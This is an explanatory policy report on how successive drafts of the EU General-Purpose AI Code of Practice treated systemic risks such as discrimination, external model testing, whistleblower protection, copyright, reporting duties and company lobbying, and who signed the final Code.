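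Sixteen organisations and individual experts made the same point in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter to Virkkunen written after 25 March 2025. They included the children's rights group 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19, CDT, the European Writers' Council, The Future Society and several academics. They argued that the Act requires model providers to assess systemic risks even if someone else must assess them too. They also argued that risks to rights depend partly on how developers train and fine-tune a model, long before anyone builds a product on it.

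The chairs had seemed to accept this in December. In drawing up the second draft's list, they also considered whether a provider could meaningfully assess a risk at the level of the model, and they allowed for cases where a provider could assess a risk but not reduce it. That seems a sensible way to treat discrimination, with the developer testing for bias and the software company dealing with what remained.

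### Fitting the companies' own frameworks

The chairs made a third argument in an explainer they put online with the third draft. According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by adopting a kind of safety framework that "many companies are already using". In these documents, developers describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

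The sixteen signatories replied that the frameworks were a poor model for this part of the Code. The explainer had cited frameworks from nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The signatories judged that all but one made no serious attempt to cover human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination.

Building on existing practice lets companies start sooner, with tests that already exist. Article 56 also requires the drafters to take international approaches into account. But it does not require them to limit the Code to the risks companies have chosen to assess. Such a limit would be circular, because companies that had done little would then have little to do under the Code. International approaches also include risks to fundamental rights. The sixteen quoted the International AI Safety Report, an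 expert review that Yoshua Bengio also chaired, which lists biased outputs, privacy violations and sexual abuse imagery as well-established harms. They also cited a catalogue of hazards by MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that developers could identify such risks in practice.

CDT used the same report to argue that the Code was becoming an international outlier. CDT got one detail wrong, claiming that the third draft omitted environmental risk altogether, but the optional list includes it.

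### What Google and Microsoft asked for

Leaked lobby papers studied by Corporate Europe Observatory show that Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, to make the assessment of discrimination risks optional. They presumably asked before the third draft, since the assessment was compulsory until that draft made it optional.

The matching words suggest that the two companies coordinated, or that both copied from a common source such as a trade association's draft. Either would be ordinary lobbying. The similarity does not show that the request caused the change. The chairs had hundreds of submissions on the second draft, other participants may have asked for the same thing, and the chairs could have reached the legal argument about Article 3(65) on their own.

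The chairs' explanation does not settle whether the companies' request influenced their decision. Elsewhere in the third draft, they often attributed changes to "stakeholder feedback" without saying whose. In the note on the compulsory list, they cited such feedback as the reason for renaming "loss of human oversight" as "loss of control", but gave only their own reasoning for removing discrimination. The sixteen signatories suspected a more general cause, that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shrink the Code so that more companies would sign. That is plausible given the explainer's emphasis on easy compliance, but no published document connects the companies' request to the chairs' decision.

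### What the final text restored

In the final *Code of Practice*, the optional list is gone. Measure 2.1 requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to do the following:

1. Compile a list of risks that could come from the model and could be systemic, based on five types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. Analyse the nature and sources of those risks.
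3. Decide on that basis which of them are systemic.
4. Add the four specified risks in any case.

The chairs gave examples that signatories "will draw upon" in the first step, including non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The chairs also added "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the possible sources of systemic risk. This lets a provider link infringements of rights to advanced capabilities, which the third draft had made difficult.

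The critics regained a duty to examine risks to rights, but discrimination was not restored to the risks that automatically count as systemic. The change came after the two letters and went in the direction requested in them, so the letters probably had some effect, but the chairs did not explain the change in their July statement.

The final text also kept the chairs' reading of the Act in the second step, where being specific to high-impact capabilities is an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk. Growing with a model's capabilities or reach is only a "contributing" characteristic. CDT's finding about dialect would therefore support treating discrimination as systemic, but might not be enough.

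Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final version because it "does not distinguish between systemic risks", which is half right. The optional tier disappeared, and any risk that a provider identifies as systemic now needs full analysis. But the four specified risks do not go through the filter, and for them a provider must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Torchio and Goodger also recommended adding discrimination to the appendix at the next review. The appendix already includes it as an example, so it would have to move to the specified list for the change to matter.

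In the recruitment example, the developer now has to put discrimination on its initial list and examine how its model might cause it. It can then conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities, and stop assessing it. The developer must record its key decisions and show the record to the AI Office on request. How much the critics' regained ground matters therefore depends largely on whether the AI Office asks for these records and is willing to dispute the decisions in them.

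## How testing, whistleblower and copyright commitments changed

Besides choosing the risks, the chairs had to decide who checks a model for them, what the AI Office learns before release, and what protects an employee who reports a danger. Whistleblower protection shrank after the second draft, while external assessment, meaning testing by experts independent of the provider, became harder for providers to avoid.

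| | Draft one | Draft two | Draft three | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External assessment before release | 17.1: "sufficient independent expert testing" | 16.1: only for "a subset" of risks | II.11.1: for all identified systemic risks, with exemptions | Appendix 3.5: external model evaluations, with exemptions |
| Whistleblowers | 19: "appropriate whistleblowing protections" | 18: detailed duties from EU law | II.13: "not retaliating against any worker" | 8.3: part of a "healthy risk culture" |
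| Performance indicators | Left for later | Dozens, many marked "potential" | None | None |
| Risk report to the AI Office | 20.3: "ahead of" the release decision | 19.4: "by the time" of release | II.14.4: "at the latest by the time" of release | 7.7: by release, with a short delay possible |
| Regular reviews | 11.3: model risks every six months; 16.1: company framework every year | 6.4 and 15: both every six months | II.8.7: model report after material changes; II.9.3: framework at least yearly | 7.6: most capable models every six months; 1.3: framework at least yearly |

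### Who tests a model before release

The first draft published by the European Commission had the broadest and vaguest rule on external assessment. It listed no exemptions, but the chairs did not define "sufficient" testing or say who counted as an independent expert. They asked participants when such testing would be counterproductive or unnecessary.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* narrowed the rule on outside assessors. A provider needed them for a risk only if it could not show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. The provider judged both points and explained its conclusion in its report on the model. If it searched in good faith and found no qualified assessor, it could rely on its own tests and say why.

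The third draft made external assessment the default. From 2 November 2025, outside assessors would have to examine every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless the model was "safely derived" (roughly, a variant of a model that already counted as safe) or at least as safe as another model on the market. The second exemption applied only if the other model had no known material safety flaws and the provider knew enough about it to make the comparison. The new model also had to score no higher than the other on leading tests of the relevant capabilities, and the provider had to foresee no new way for it to cause systemic harm.

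If a company's new model were slightly better than its last one at finding security holes in software, the company could argue under the second draft that the difference added no real risk. Under the third draft, the higher score would normally rule out the comparison with the older model, and the company would have to look for outside assessors.

Two organisations disagreed about how the third draft changed external assessment. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, wrote on 28 March 2025 that the draft had weakened it and that Measure II.11.1 left significant room for exemptions based on a company's internal expertise or on "similarly safe" models. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the same draft for making it harder for providers to "self-exclude".

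The institute is mostly right about the change from the second draft to the third. Measure II.11.1 contains no exemption for internal expertise; WITNESS may have been thinking of the second draft, where expertise mattered. A provider that found no assessor had previously only needed to justify the missing assessment, but it now also had to treat the gap as an added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

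WITNESS has a better case if the comparison is with the first draft, which had no exemptions. The third draft also dropped the second draft's provision that a lack of internal expertise alone triggered external assessment, although a provider needed qualified people to make the safety comparison.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

The chairs' notes to the second and third drafts record objections to compulsory testing from providers and other participants. Some wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few qualified evaluators and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that it would turn into approval before release, which the AI Act does not require. Other participants worried about trade secrets, or about the AI Office acting as an evaluator.

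Recital 114 of the Act refers to adversarial testing through internal or independent external testing, "as appropriate". A provider could reasonably read this as leaving the choice to the company, but the chairs read it as allowing them to specify in the Code when external testing was appropriate.

The shortage of evaluators in early 2025 was a good reason to phase the duty in, as the chairs did in the third draft with the grace period to November. It is a weaker reason to make testing permanently voluntary, since few people will become evaluators if no company has to hire them. The fear of an approval system also looks exaggerated, because the chairs gave assessors no veto and the second draft expressly let a company disagree with an assessor's conclusions if it said so in its report. On the burden, the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a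 small fraction of the computing needed to train a model covered by these rules.

interface (2025), a European technology policy think tank, called the question "fiercely contested" and argued for stringent third-party assessment. So did a letter of 25 June 2025 whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Daron Acemoglu and Stuart Russell, none of whom was among the thirteen chairs. Hinton and Acemoglu are Nobel laureates, and Russell is a leading computer scientist. The letter gave the demand famous backers 15 days before publication, but the third draft had already made external assessment the default, so its authors were mostly defending a position that the chairs had taken in March.

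The final text published by the European Commission requires external testing, which some companies had wanted to be voluntary. Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must test a model unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or the provider cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The duty is a little narrower than in the third draft, from March, which required outsiders to assess the systemic risks more broadly. It now covers model evaluations, so an evaluator might measure how well a model writes malicious software without judging whether the company's safeguards are good enough.

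### Indicators and reports

Some performance indicators in the second draft were more demanding than others. One measured the share of commitments for which a company's safety framework described a procedure. The target was 100 percent, which a company could reach by writing more procedures. Under the more demanding indicators, companies would rerun all the tests relevant to the highest tier of risk every six months, and half of those relevant to lower tiers, and would give independent assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a request.

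The chairs dropped every indicator in the third draft. They wrote in the version published by the European Commission that they had "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments". This was true of serious incidents, which companies previously had to report "without undue delay". The third draft gave them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity incident, and ten or fifteen for other kinds of harm. It also required them to keep the records for 36 months instead of 12.

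The third draft also required providers to give the AI Office more information early on. Within four weeks of notifying the office that a model would fall into the systemic-risk tier, a provider had to send an assessment of that model, including available forecasts of its capabilities and plans for reducing its risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute welcomed this kind of early sharing but wanted it to be more robust.

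Routine reviews became looser, however. The chairs removed a check, due six months after a model's release, of whether the company had followed its own framework. Companies also had to reassess a released model only when something material had changed, instead of every six months. The chairs, who seldom named the source of a change so plainly, explained that many participants, "in particular providers", had complained of paperwork with too little benefit.

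Providers had already won a concession on timing in December. Under the first draft, the AI Office would have received the full risk report before the company decided to release a model. Providers objected that this might suggest they needed approval, and the chairs moved the deadline to the release. In the second draft, the chairs still encouraged companies to send the report two weeks before release, but they dropped this from the third.

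The final text brings back a six-monthly update for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions. But a company may send the AI Office its full report up to 15 business days, or three weeks, after release if it acts in good faith and provides an interim report. The firm deadline before release applies to the general framework, which a company must confirm at least two weeks beforehand, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final text.

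Each revision reduced what companies would have to publish. Under the second draft, they would publish their frameworks and model reports, or similar documents, with sensitive parts removed. The third draft required this only "where necessary" for assessing and reducing risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, objected that the third draft dramatically limited transparency and that providers had to disclose only "contact details". This was an overstatement for systemic-risk models, because their providers still had a conditional duty to publish. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the final version says companies should publish high-level summaries when needed to reduce risks, and it exempts "similarly safe" models.

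### Whistleblowers

The first draft committed companies to set up reporting channels for whistleblowers, give them "appropriate" protection, and tell staff about an AI Office mailbox for complaints if one existed. At the request of various participants, the chairs restated the main duties from the EU's whistleblower directive in the second draft. A company with more than 50 employees would have to acknowledge a report within seven days, give feedback within three months, and protect the whistleblower from dismissal, demotion or harassment. Proposed indicators covered anonymous channels, yearly awareness training and response times.

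The chairs cut almost all of this in March, leaving only a promise not to retaliate against workers who gave the authorities information about systemic risks, and to remind workers of the mailbox every year. They said that paraphrasing a directive might create legal uncertainty about what it required, so they mentioned the directive in an explanatory recital instead.

The Ada Lovelace Institute said that the protections had been "seemingly stripped back", which is a fair description of the text. But the duties copied from the directive still applied, because it bound companies independently of the Code. The real loss was the indicators, which went beyond those duties. The promise not to retaliate was a gain because it covered companies with fewer than 50 employees, which the directive generally does not.

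The final text also removed the separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers. Measure 8.3 instead lists not retaliating as one of several examples of a "healthy risk culture", which makes a clear breach harder to identify.

In their July 2025 statement, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs themselves named whistleblower protection as a gap and recommended a dedicated channel at the AI Office. They said it should allow anonymous communication and give people the same rights as the national channels, including clear rules on trade secrets and on going public. The AI Office opened a reporting channel in November 2025, but the directive's protection against retaliation did not cover reports of AI Act breaches until 2 August 2026.

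### Copyright

Companies often train models on datasets that others have collected. The first draft required "reasonable copyright due diligence" before a company signed a contract for such data. The second draft specified that this meant making "reasonable and proportionate efforts" to obtain assurances about copyright, checking whether they were plausible and, in some cases, examining random samples. The third draft dropped due diligence and required only "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the collector's web crawler had obeyed robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may not copy from a website. The second draft let rightsholders complain about the unauthorised use of a specific work, but the third let them complain only about a company's failure to keep its commitments.

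On 28 March 2025 a broad coalition of rightsholders' organisations refused to support the third draft and said that having no code at all would be better. Their objection to the weaker wording was well founded, and the final version was even less favourable to them on datasets, since it has no measure on data from third parties. It was more favourable on model output, because companies must now use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected works, where the third draft asked for reasonable efforts to limit memorisation. The coalition nevertheless said at the end of July that it was dissatisfied.

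### Pressure from Meta and Washington

In February 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the company would not sign the Code as it stood in the second draft. The third draft came out about a month later, without the indicators and with fewer routine reviews. But many others had also complained about paperwork, and the third draft tightened external assessment, which would be surprising if the chairs had simply been giving in to Meta's threat.

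In April, after the written consultation had closed, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The later cuts to public reporting matched what industry wanted, but it is unclear how much the letter contributed to them. External evaluation remained compulsory.

### The final Code and its signatories

In July, the chairs of the safety chapter defended the result by citing "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", but did not say which trade-offs they regretted. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, which may well be right, since few others existed. That claim is also compatible with the Ada Lovelace Institute's judgement of the third draft, that the Code would for now be more useful as a compliance tool than for robustly raising safety standards.

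Much of their statement was about what the Commission still had to do:

- **Updates.** Review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and allow emergency changes in very rare cases.
- **Staff.** Expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, with higher pay and faster hiring for technical experts.
- **Foresight.** Set up a unit to follow the frontier of AI development. The chairs had noticed that the office's staff were always working to urgent deadlines, so that this was "nobody's job".

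Without enough technical staff, the AI Office could hardly challenge a company that called its own model "similarly safe" or said it had found no qualified evaluator.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. Google had reservations, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no large Chinese developer.

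The Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, a day before the rules began to apply. The AI Office said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith and help them comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The first review of the Code is due around the same time.
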